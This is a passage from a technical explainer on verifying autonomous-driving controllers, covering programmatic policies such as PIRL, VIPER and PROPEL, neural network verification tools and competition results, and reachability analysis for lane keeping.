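The programs' steering commands varied much less than the networks', with a standard deviation of 0.13 against 0.60 on CG-Speedway-1 and 0.25 against 0.90 on Aalborg. But the networks were easy to beat on this measure. The highest possible standard deviation is 1, for a driver who spends half the time at full left and half at full right, so the Aalborg network's score was close to the worst possible. Standard deviation also ignores the order of the commands, although Verma and colleagues' plot and video do show the network's steering changing abruptly.

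The programs were slower. A lap took 1:01.56 instead of 0:54.27 on CG-Speedway-1 and 2:38.87 instead of 1:49.66 on Aalborg. The program's average speed on Aalborg was 31% lower, which by itself would roughly halve the sideways acceleration in a bend. Any driver could therefore have achieved some of the gain in ride smoothness by slowing down.

Lower speed may also explain the most striking result, which is that the programs finished four tracks they had not trained on while the networks crashed on all of them. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested this explanation by training new networks with a more cautious reward:

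reward = β × (speed along the track) − (speed across the track) − speed × (distance from the centre)

The original experiments used β = 1. With β = 0.5, going faster stops increasing the reward once the car is halfway between the centre and the edge, even if it points straight ahead. The table shows average lap times and how many cautious networks finished each unseen track.

| Track | PIRL program | Original network | Cautious network |
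|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:41 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:52 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The cautious networks trained on Aalborg finished both unseen tracks and were faster than the program on all three. This is good evidence that the original networks failed because of what their reward encouraged, not because they were networks. But caution doesn't explain everything, because on CG-Speedway-1 the program was faster than the cautious networks and finished both unseen tracks, which some of the networks did not. Training was also unreliable, since only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete CG-Speedway-1 and only 4 of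 15 learned to complete Aalborg.

The programs had a clearer advantage when sensors failed. Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the engine-speed and position readings half of the time. On CG-Speedway-1, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

### A smoothness proof by hand

Verma and colleagues used automated tools to prove a smoothness property of the accelerator program. If the sizes of the recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program is short enough that this can be checked with simple arithmetic.

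The derivative term depends on the last two engine speeds, so its change depends on the last two changes in engine speed, which together are below 0.006. The proportional and integral terms also each change by at most their coefficient times 0.006. The condition does not restrict the car's position, so the target may switch between 0.44 and 0.40 at the same moment. This switch affects the proportional term once and the integral term five times.

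| Source of the change | Calculation | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative term | 48.79 × 0.006 | 0.293 |
| Proportional term | 3.97 × 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Integral term | 0.01 × 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| Switch of target | 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 | 0.161 |
| Total | | about 0.48 |

All four changes can point in the same direction, so the proved bound of 0.49 is nearly as tight as possible. According to Verma and colleagues, the original network was too large for any verifier then available to prove such a property in a reasonable time.

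The paper reports a similar proof for steering. If the recent changes in position add up to less than 0.006, the steering command changes by less than 0.11. The steering programs printed in the paper do not satisfy this bound. If the car's position holds steady and then shifts by 0.005, the Aalborg program changes its command by 51 × 0.005, or about 0.25. For the printed programs, a bound of 0.11 would require a total change in position below about 0.002. The proof may have used a different program or a smaller limit on the change in position. Anyone can find this discrepancy with a calculator, which is an argument for readable policies.

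### How much the proof establishes

The accelerator command runs from 0 to 1. A change of 0.48 in a single step is nearly half the pedal's travel, so the proof rules out only the most abrupt changes. It also applies only while the engine speed is almost constant, which excludes hard acceleration and gear changes.

The "if" condition also makes the program less smooth. When the car's position crosses 0.001, the command jumps by 0.16 however small the movement, so the program has no finite Lipschitz constant.

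Verma and colleagues also proved that, for all sensor readings within their normal ranges, the steering command stays between −101.08 and 101.08 and the acceleration command between −54.53 and 53.03. They acknowledge that these bounds are not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator limits commands to their permitted ranges. The steering bound comes from a case that the specification allowed but no real car could produce, in which the car is at one edge of the track in one reading and at the opposite edge in the next. The derivative term alone then reaches 49.98 × 2, or 99.96.

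The large derivative coefficient would matter more if a network estimated the car's position from camera images, because TORCS supplies exact positions. If the network's error changed by 5 centimetres between two frames on a track 10 metres wide, p would shift by 0.01 and the steering command by about 0.5, or half of full lock. A program can therefore give a smooth ride with clean inputs and still have poor function smoothness.

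The proofs covered only the program's inputs and outputs, so none of them showed that the car stays on the track. Showing that would require a mathematical model of how the car responds to the program's commands.

### Decision trees and a proof that includes the surroundings

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) proved in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that a policy succeeds at its task, though in a much simpler environment. Their method, VIPER, turns a network into a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs.

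VIPER also collects the network's advice on situations the tree reaches, but it concentrates on those where a mistake would be costly. It samples each situation s in proportion to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward the network expects if it continues to act as usual, and Q(s, a) is the reward it expects if it takes action a once and then continues as usual. The difference is small when any action will do and large when the wrong one loses the game. For the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to play perfectly, while the same approach without this weighting needed 7,967.

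The proof concerned a simplified Pong in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half always returns there within a fixed number of steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so the paddle never loses.

The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one rule to the tree, and the solver then proved that the revised tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

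This proof covers the closed loop because a few simple equations describe the whole game. Bastani and colleagues could not produce such a proof for the original Atari Pong, for which they had no such equations. Traffic is far harder to describe. Their trees also received numbers such as the ball's position and speed, not images.

Decision trees have two further drawbacks for driving. If each path through the tree ends in a fixed steering angle, the steering command jumps whenever an input crosses a threshold. Large trees are also very hard to read. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree achieved 96% of the network's reward but had 9,757 nodes.

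### Narrowing the performance gap

PIRL and VIPER both copy a finished network, so they inherit its failures, and the copy may perform worse because a short program cannot express everything the network does. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (PROPEL), instead improved the program and the network in turn. The method starts with a program π and trains a network f to make small corrections to it:

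h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

Here s is what the car senses and λ limits the size of the corrections. The method then searches for a new program that imitates the combined policy h. After that, it discards the network and repeats the process. It can use either PID programs or decision trees.

The table shows median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs and the share of runs that ended in a crash. It omits the lap time where more than half of the runs crashed.

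| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PIRL | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| VIPER | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PROPEL, PID program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
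| PROPEL, tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

PROPEL's programs were faster than PIRL's and crashed much less often. Much of the reliability came from the hand-written program it started from, which was very slow but never crashed. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, most runs again crashed on Ruudskogen and Alpine 2.

The results also show that readability came at the expense of speed. The trees were faster than the PID programs on every track, and matched or beat the network on four of the five, but they coped less well with new tracks. Of the 20 pairs of a training track and a different test track, the PID programs usually finished in 10, the trees in 5 and the networks in 2. The programs' advantage is real, but they still crashed in half of the pairs, so PIRL's four successes out of four gave too favourable an impression.

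Verma and colleagues also proved, in 0.49 seconds, a smoothness property for one of the new accelerator programs. If recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.003, the command changes by less than 0.63. The same hand calculation as before gives a limit of about 0.39, so the proved bound is correct but loose. A solver only checks whether the bound it is given holds, without searching for the tightest one.

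### Language models as programmers

Recent methods use a language model to write the policy, so they don't need a narrow template. In *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one model instance plans driving tactics in plain English and another turns them into a decision tree in Python. When the car ahead is too close and getting closer quickly, a typical tactic is to change lanes if there is room and otherwise slow down. After a crash in the simulator, a third instance reads a report of the vehicles' movements and decides whether the tactic or the code was at fault.

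The finished tree runs without the language model, so it responds quickly, and an engineer can edit its rules directly. Zeng and colleagues report that it drove better in their simulator than policies trained by reinforcement learning. But the tree takes the number of lanes and the positions and speeds of vehicles as input, so another system would have to extract these from camera images.

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise readable control programs and kept the best ones. The programs earned a lower average reward than neural networks, but Guo and colleagues report that the programs were more reliable on safety-critical measures.

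### Programs and camera images

*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents Python programs that drive directly from images. A language model wrote each program using the code of earlier ones and pictures of how they had driven. In the game Car Racing, where the input is a 96-by-96-pixel colour image, the programs performed about as well as a network trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the same number of attempts.

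The game shows a grey track on green ground from directly above, so simple colour comparisons can locate the edges. On a real road, shadows, rain and worn markings would make such rules fail, and a program with enough exceptions to handle them might be no easier to understand than a network.

*CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses code only for the part of driving that has well-understood equations. Its planner takes images from four cameras, and a network proposes several paths. A program then simulates how the car would follow each path from its current speed, acceleration and rate of turn. If the car is turning left and a path bears right, for instance, the simulated car must first stop turning left. The program compares the simulated motion with the previous plan and the car's recent movements, and scores smoother transitions higher. A second learned model uses the images to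 predict collisions and breaches of road rules, and the planner combines its score with the program's.

CodeWAM scored 93.6 out of 100 on the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, against 91.7 for the best rival in the comparison. It scored 100 for comfort, but so did many rivals without such a program, so the result is weak evidence that the code made the ride smoother. Better evidence of the program's value is that it also improved two existing planners without retraining.

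People can read and check the program, but the networks still interpret the images. To allow for errors in the networks' predictions, the planner leaves its default path only if another path's predicted score is better by a set margin. A proof about the code could establish a limit on how abruptly the simulated car changes direction, but it could not show that the network had detected a pedestrian.

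## Proving bounds on a steering network's output

PIRL's programs are short enough to check with a calculator. A ReLU network is also a formula, built from additions, multiplications and ReLU units, but it is far too long to check that way, so researchers have written tools that automatically compute proven bounds on its output. These tools now handle some very large networks, but only for sets of inputs that someone can define precisely.

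### A network with two ReLU units

Let s be the strength of glare from a low sun, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose that glare shifts a network's steering command by

f(s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(2s − 1)

degrees. A tester who tries the car without glare and in full glare finds no shift either time, because f(0) = 0 − 0 and f(1) = 1 − 1. At half strength the shift is 0.5 degrees, as large as the motorway flick in the earlier example.

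A few more tests would probably reveal this peak, but they could not rule out a higher one between the tested values. A proof has to cover every s. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. ReLU(s) lies between 0 and 1. Since 2s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(2s − 1) also lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1.

This bound is correct but four times as wide as the true range, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same s. The output could reach 1 only if s were 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second.

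Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5 the second unit is off, so f(s) = s, which rises from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5 both units are on, so f(s) = s − (2s − 1) = 1 − s, which falls back to 0. So the output stays between 0 and 0.5 for every s. The split works only if the calculation keeps the output as a formula in s, because interval arithmetic on the upper half would still give −0.5 to 1.

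### Exact solvers

To prove that the shift never exceeds 0.6 degrees, an exact solver searches for a counterexample, an s between 0 and 1 with f(s) > 0.6. If the solver proves that none exists, the bound holds.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, proves bounds on a network's output with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that combines yes-or-no choices with arithmetic. Here the choices are whether each ReLU is on or off. Once they are all fixed, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. Reluplex puts off each choice for as long as possible, because it can often reach an answer without making them all. Its 2019 successor, Marabou, extended the approach to more kinds of network.

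A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Reluplex is both sound and complete, while interval arithmetic is only sound, since its bound of 1 does not show whether the shift in the example can exceed 0.6.

The computation a complete verifier needs depends on the number of undecided ReLUs, whose inputs are positive for some members of the input set and negative for others. In the example, the first unit is decided because s is never negative, and only the second is undecided. With 20 undecided units there are up to about a million combinations of on and off, and with 50 there are up to about 10¹⁵. Solvers can skip most combinations in practice, but no known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case.

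Proving bounds on a ReLU network's output is hard partly because such a network can encode a logical formula. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems that turn formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. Proving a bound on such a network settles whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, which is a famously hard problem. Another set contains networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

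Tools have nevertheless improved greatly on small networks. A standard test uses 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes per property.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation gives up completeness in return for speed. CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

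αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear bound in terms of the network's inputs. Unlike interval arithmetic, this keeps track of inputs that several units share.

In the example, z is 2s − 1, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is simply s. This gives f(s) ≥ s − s = 0, which is the exact minimum. The lower line gives

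f(s) ≤ s − α(2s − 1).

The right-hand side is s if α is 0 and 1 − s if α is 1, so it can be as large as 1 in either case. If α is 0.5, it equals 0.5 for every s, which is the exact maximum. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound. It finds the exact range for this tiny network without splitting, but in a deep network the small errors from each pair of lines add up.

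### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks. If the bounds are too loose to settle a property, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. It computes new bounds for both cases, discards the cases where they prove the property, and splits the rest again. β-CROWN (2021) includes the on-or-off assumptions in the bound propagation itself, so a GPU can process many cases at once. The verifier can also split the range of an input, as in the example.

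The competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main part of the competition, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound and other refinements, proved 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

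### Turning finitely many checks into a proof

Another way to prove a bound is to use a Lipschitz constant. In the example, the slope is 1 up to the peak and −1 after it, so the Lipschitz constant L is 1. Suppose a tester checks only s = 0.25 and s = 0.75, and finds a shift of 0.25 degrees at both. Every other s is within 0.25 of one of these points, so its shift can differ from 0.25 degrees by at most 0.25 degrees. The two checks therefore prove that the shift stays between 0 and 0.5 degrees for every s.

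The exact L is rarely available, and a looser value weakens the result. Adding the slopes of the two units gives L ≤ 3, and the same two checks then prove only a range of −0.5 to 1. With this bound, guaranteeing an upper bound within 0.05 of the true maximum would take 30 evenly spaced checks.

With several inputs, the verifier divides the input set into boxes and evaluates the network at the centre c of each. For a box whose diagonal has length D, every x in the box satisfies

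f(c) − LD/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ f(c) + LD/2.

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) combines this formula with branch and bound. It computes an upper limit on L once, then repeatedly splits the boxes with the lowest lower bounds. On a simple control task with two inputs, it needed about 1,100 splits for a tolerance of 0.1 and 8,800 for a tolerance of 0.001. For a network trained to have a lower Lipschitz constant, these numbers fell to about 200 and 2,900. Function smoothness therefore reduces the computation needed to verify a network, as well as making its output steadier.

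Their largest example had six inputs, whereas DAVE-2's input image has 39,600 (200 by 66 pixels in three channels). If each input can change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the changed image can be up to 0.01 × √39,600, or about 2 units, from the original. With an L of 0.2 degrees per unit, as in the earlier example, the steering could change by up to 0.4 degrees, more than half of the 0.77 degrees that the 200-metre bend requires. A network trained without a limit on L is likely to have a much larger L.

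Splitting the input box into smaller boxes and checking each one hardly helps. To halve the uncertainty, the verifier must halve every edge of the box, which produces 2³⁹⁶⁰⁰ smaller boxes, a number with almost 12,000 digits. For images, splitting undecided ReLUs or describing the set of images with only a few numbers therefore usually works better.

### How large a network can tools verify?

The annual verification competition gives the best comparison of current tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported that eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a required output and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer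 and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

α,β-CROWN won again, with correct answers to 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code, came a close second with 92%. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
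| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The largest network, VGG-16, has more than 500 times as many parameters as DAVE-2. But each of the 18 proofs covers only small changes to one image, so they don't establish that VGG-16 classifies images correctly in general. The changes affect anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers.

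The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on its type, not just its size. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply and normalise signals in ways that are harder to enclose between straight lines, so the benchmark's designers shrank theirs to two or three layers. They also removed the easiest properties, so the 77 unsettled problems make transformers look somewhat harder to verify than they are. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, but the designers had also removed most properties with known counterexamples, so this benchmark would be unlikely to expose false proofs.

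Current driving models are far larger. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as VGG-16, and even the planned in-vehicle version would have about 14 times as many. Models that produce written reasoning are normally transformers, which the competition's driving-related problems hardly cover. Today's tools could prove properties of a network the size of DAVE-2, but not of a whole current driving model.

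Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The competition report describes networks of the same design that classify small photographs. The version trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stayed correct under any such change. For the version trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

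The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Some of these may have been faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. SobolBox samples the network to search for its highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it finds satisfy the requirement. This is the same mistake as testing only the two ends in the glare example. SobolBox was wrong twice on the generated images of vehicles.

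Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A proof with a very narrow margin may therefore not hold for the software in the car. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Choosing the set of images

Since no formula picks out all the images that show a road, verifiers work with narrower sets.

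The most common set of images to prove a bound for is all those in which each pixel is within ε of its value in a recorded image. The proof then covers every pattern of errors up to that size, including sensor noise and changes an attacker designs to mislead the network. But it covers very few of the changes that occur on a drive. If a white lane marking has a brightness of 0.8 and the asphalt beside it 0.2, moving the image sideways by one pixel changes pixels at the edge of the marking by 0.6, about 150 times an ε of 1/255.

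Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) note in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a range wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images no camera can form. Instead of widening the range, they blend a clear image with a foggy or dark one.

Even sets based on real camera movements are tiny when a verifier describes them pixel by pixel. In one competition benchmark, indoor cameras move by around a hundredth of a millimetre. The benchmark records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and allows every combination of values in between. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems. By comparison, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 67 centimetres between frames at 30 frames a second.

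Two numbers are enough to describe a change in brightness and contrast. If x is the original image, the altered image is cx + b, where c changes the contrast and b the brightness. The verifier can add this formula as an extra layer in front of the network and treat c and b as the inputs. It can then split the ranges of c and b into small pieces, which would be impractical with thousands of separate pixels as inputs.

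If every pixel becomes up to 10% brighter or darker, a pixel of brightness 0.8 changes by up to 0.08, or about 20/255. The set therefore includes much larger changes than a typical pixel range, but only those that affect the whole image in the same way. A proof over this set could establish the steering requirement from the opening section for the bend, but it would not cover a tree's shadow across half the road or glare in one corner.

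A generative model, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image, can describe richer changes. Feeding its images to the steering network F gives a combined network F(G(z)) with only a few inputs, and the verifier then proves a bound that holds for every z in a chosen range. In one benchmark, the inputs are an aircraft's sideways position on a taxiway, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's problems.

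Such a proof covers only images that G can produce. If G never learned to generate wet roads, the proof doesn't cover them, and if G generates unrealistic images, the steering network has to satisfy the property on those too. A counterexample can also result from an error in the image generator rather than in the network being tested. In the benchmark with generated images of a vehicle ahead, one network draws the vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates that distance. α,β-CROWN disproved 12 of the 21 properties, but the estimate may have been wrong because the first network had drawn the vehicle in the wrong place.

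### An attempt to build a verified navigation network

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) report how hard it was to verify even a small network for a toy-sized robot car. They took 385 images of a track made of Lego road plates, reduced them to 112 by 112 grey pixels to make verification easier, and used them to train a network with about 234,000 parameters to find the centre of the path.

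The property they wanted to prove was

if |x − x₀| ≤ ε for every pixel, then |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ δ for both coordinates,

where x₀ is a recorded image and N(x) is the predicted position of the path's centre. They trained one version of the network normally. For the other, they added a penalty for violating the property, calculated on altered images that they had chosen to make the violation as large as possible. The penalty greatly increased how often the network satisfied the property in tests, but this was not a proof.

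Most of the verification tools then failed for practical reasons. α,β-CROWN was designed mainly for classifiers, which choose among categories, so it would have needed modification to handle this network, which outputs coordinates. Reluplex and another solver did not support some of the network's operations. One tool stopped with an error, and another ran but could not determine whether the property held.

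Another tool, NNV, did produce bounds. For one image and an ε of 0.001, it proved that the normally trained network would place the path's centre between 9 and 107 pixels across and between 19 and 97 pixels down. The horizontal range covers 88% of the image's width. With an ε of 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. The bounds were no better for the network trained with the penalty.

Bukhari and colleagues interpret these bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds may simply be loose, like the range of −1 to 1 in the two-ReLU example. Searching for the altered image that moves the output furthest would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the search found an image that moved the predicted centre by 40 pixels, the network would clearly be sensitive. If the largest movement it found was only 2 pixels, that would suggest the bounds were loose.

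Some practical obstacles have since become smaller. Tools in the 2026 competition handled networks with numerical outputs and with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area. Bukhari and colleagues had considered max-pooling a major difficulty. Their more basic warning, that proofs around recorded images give no guarantee for unrecorded images, still applies.

### SEVIN

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a generative model to extend verification beyond individual recorded images. Their method, SEVIN, starts with images recorded in the CARLA simulator and reduced to 80 by 64 grey pixels. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into eight numbers with its encoder and to reconstruct the image from them with its decoder.

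SEVIN groups the images by steering command and encodes each group. It then samples points near the centre of each encoded group, encloses them in the smallest possible convex shape, and enlarges this shape slightly. Finally, it connects the decoder to the steering network and uses α,β-CROWN to bound the steering for every point in the shape.

Parameshwaran and Wang tested two steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18. A standard ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, more than 40 times as many as DAVE-2. The tests covered five properties. One required the steering to be left or zero throughout the left-turn region, and another required it to be right or zero throughout the right-turn region. The other three each required the steering to stay within a set range in the corresponding region: −0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, or 0.1 to 0.4.

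Both networks satisfied all five properties on the regions built from unaltered images, and each proof took less than a second. Parameshwaran and Wang then trained new autoencoders on data that also included images with altered brightness or added blur.

| Altered images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 80–120% | Failed one property | Satisfied all five |
| Brightness 60–140% | Failed one property | Satisfied all five |
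| Brightness 50–150% | Not reported | Failed two properties |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | Satisfied all five | Satisfied all five |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | Failed one property | Satisfied all five |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | Not reported | Satisfied all five |

NvidiaNet's failures all concerned the range from 0.1 to 0.4. The blur results are less certain because the paper's text describes failures that are missing from its results table.

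Parameshwaran and Wang also used α,β-CROWN to check the left and right properties directly on brightness-altered images, allowing each pixel to vary within a set range. This took 3 to 5 seconds, about 7 to 11 times as long as with SEVIN. The comparison is only partly fair, since the two methods cover different sets of images and SEVIN's time excludes training the autoencoder.

SEVIN's proofs apply to images reconstructed by its decoder rather than to the original camera images. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the network steers almost identically for an original image and its reconstruction, and aim for a difference of about 1%. They can measure this difference on recorded images but have not proved a bound on it for new ones. For example, if the decoder blurs away a distant cyclist, the proof covers only the image without the cyclist.

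It is also unclear how images are assigned to the left-turn region. The text describes the steering commands recorded in the simulator, but the formula groups images by the steering network's own output. Under the formula, if the network wrongly steered left on some right-hand bends, those images would be in the left-turn region. The proof would then show that the network steers consistently for similar images, but not that it steers correctly.

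Finally, the regions may leave out most of the images in each group. SEVIN keeps only points within two standard deviations of the group's centre. That distance covers about 95% of cases for a single normally distributed number, but only about 14% for eight independent ones with the same spread, because small deviations in several directions add up. The real groups may not be distributed this way, but the images furthest from the centre are likely to be the unusual ones, where a guarantee would be most useful.

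## From a proof about images to a proof about driving

The proofs in the previous section concern a single steering command, for one image or a set of similar images. But whether a car stays in its lane depends on hundreds of commands in a row, each of which changes the images that follow.

The specification for the 200-metre bend required a command between 0.6 and 0.9 degrees to the left, and the bend needs 0.77. A network that outputs 0.6 degrees in every frame meets the specification, but the car drifts from the middle of the lane to the edge in about 1.9 seconds. A network that alternates between 0.65 and 0.89 degrees also meets it, but its errors cancel and the car stays near the middle. A network can also break the specification harmlessly. If one command is wrong by a degree for a thirtieth of a second, the car turns only a quarter of a degree too far, which later commands can correct.

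Those later commands depend on images from the car's new position, which the original proof does not cover. The network may steer back towards the centre or make the error worse.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) argues for proving the safety of the whole system, partly because a network trained on examples has no full specification of its own. For instance, proofs about each of the 45 collision-avoidance networks from the verification competition do not show that two aircraft will never come within 500 feet of each other. Clavière and colleagues modelled the two aircraft and the networks together, from the moment the other aircraft comes within sensor range, and computed where the aircraft could go over the next 20 seconds.

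### Reachability analysis

This kind of calculation is called reachability analysis. Let s be the state of the car, such as its position, heading and speed. The camera P turns the state into an image, the policy π turns the image into a command, and the car's motion f produces the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(P(sₜ))).

The analysis applies this step to every possible starting state at once, which gives the set of all states the car could be in one step later. It then applies the step to that set, and so on. If none of these sets touches the edge of the lane, the car cannot leave the lane during the steps analysed. If a later set also lies entirely inside the starting set, the argument repeats indefinitely, as in the Pong proof.

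Suppose a car starts within 40 centimetres of the lane's centre. At each step, the policy estimates this offset to within 10 centimetres and corrects by half of its estimate. The new offset is at most half the old one plus 5 centimetres, so the car is within 25 centimetres of the centre after one step and within 17.5 after two. Every step that starts within 40 centimetres of the centre ends within 25, so the car never leaves the lane.

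Computing the exact sets is rarely feasible, so tools enclose each one in a simple shape such as a box. Entesari and colleagues point out that the extra space in these shapes compounds over time, which researchers call the wrapping effect. They reduce it by rotating the boxes to align with the directions in which simulated trajectories spread out.

The sets also grow when the analysis ignores how quantities depend on each other, as in interval arithmetic. In the example, the estimate lies between −50 and 50 centimetres, so the correction lies between −25 and 25. A tool that treats the correction as unrelated to the offset calculates that the car could be 65 centimetres out after one step and 102 after two, which is over the lane marking.

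Quan, Kim and Chung (2023), in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*, applied reachability analysis to lane keeping. They trained a network to copy a conventional controller that knew in advance how the car's speed would change. The enclosing shape is an ellipsoid whose size σ follows

σₖ₊₁ = ρ²σₖ + d,

where d limits the combined effect of disturbances and the road's curvature. If ρ is below 1, old errors fade and σ cannot settle above d/(1 − ρ²), which limits how far the car can stray from the lane's centre.

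In their proof, the network receives the car's offset and heading error directly as numbers, so the proof doesn't need to model a camera. A proof about a steering network that uses images also needs a mathematical description of P, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method can describe the wide range of images a system may encounter in the real world.

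### Laser scanners in known buildings

P is easier to describe for a laser scanner, or LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along each beam. In a building with a known floor plan, geometry determines what the scanner should measure from any position.

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) divides a floor plan into regions within which each of the robot's lidar beams always hits the same wall. Inside such a region, the measurements are a linear function of the robot's position plus a constant. A solver can then combine this function with the ReLU network controlling the robot and the robot's motion to find which regions it could enter next. This gives a set of starting positions from which the robot provably never hits an obstacle, though the set may leave out some safe positions.

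With 298 beams and 12 obstacle corners, dividing the floor plan took 87 seconds and produced 142,487 regions. Analysing the network took much longer. For a single region, finding every possible on-off combination of 62 ReLUs took 53 seconds when they formed two layers and three and a half hours when they formed three. The method also requires the scanner to face the same way throughout, which suits a drone that slides sideways but not a car that turns.

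*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) included turning. Its small racing car drives down a hallway at up to 2.4 metres per second and rounds a right-angled corner. Once the heading can change, the measured distance is the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the wall, so a small uncertainty in heading can change the measurement a great deal. If the wall is 0.75 metres away, the measurement is 4.3 metres at 80 degrees and 4.8 metres at 81 degrees.

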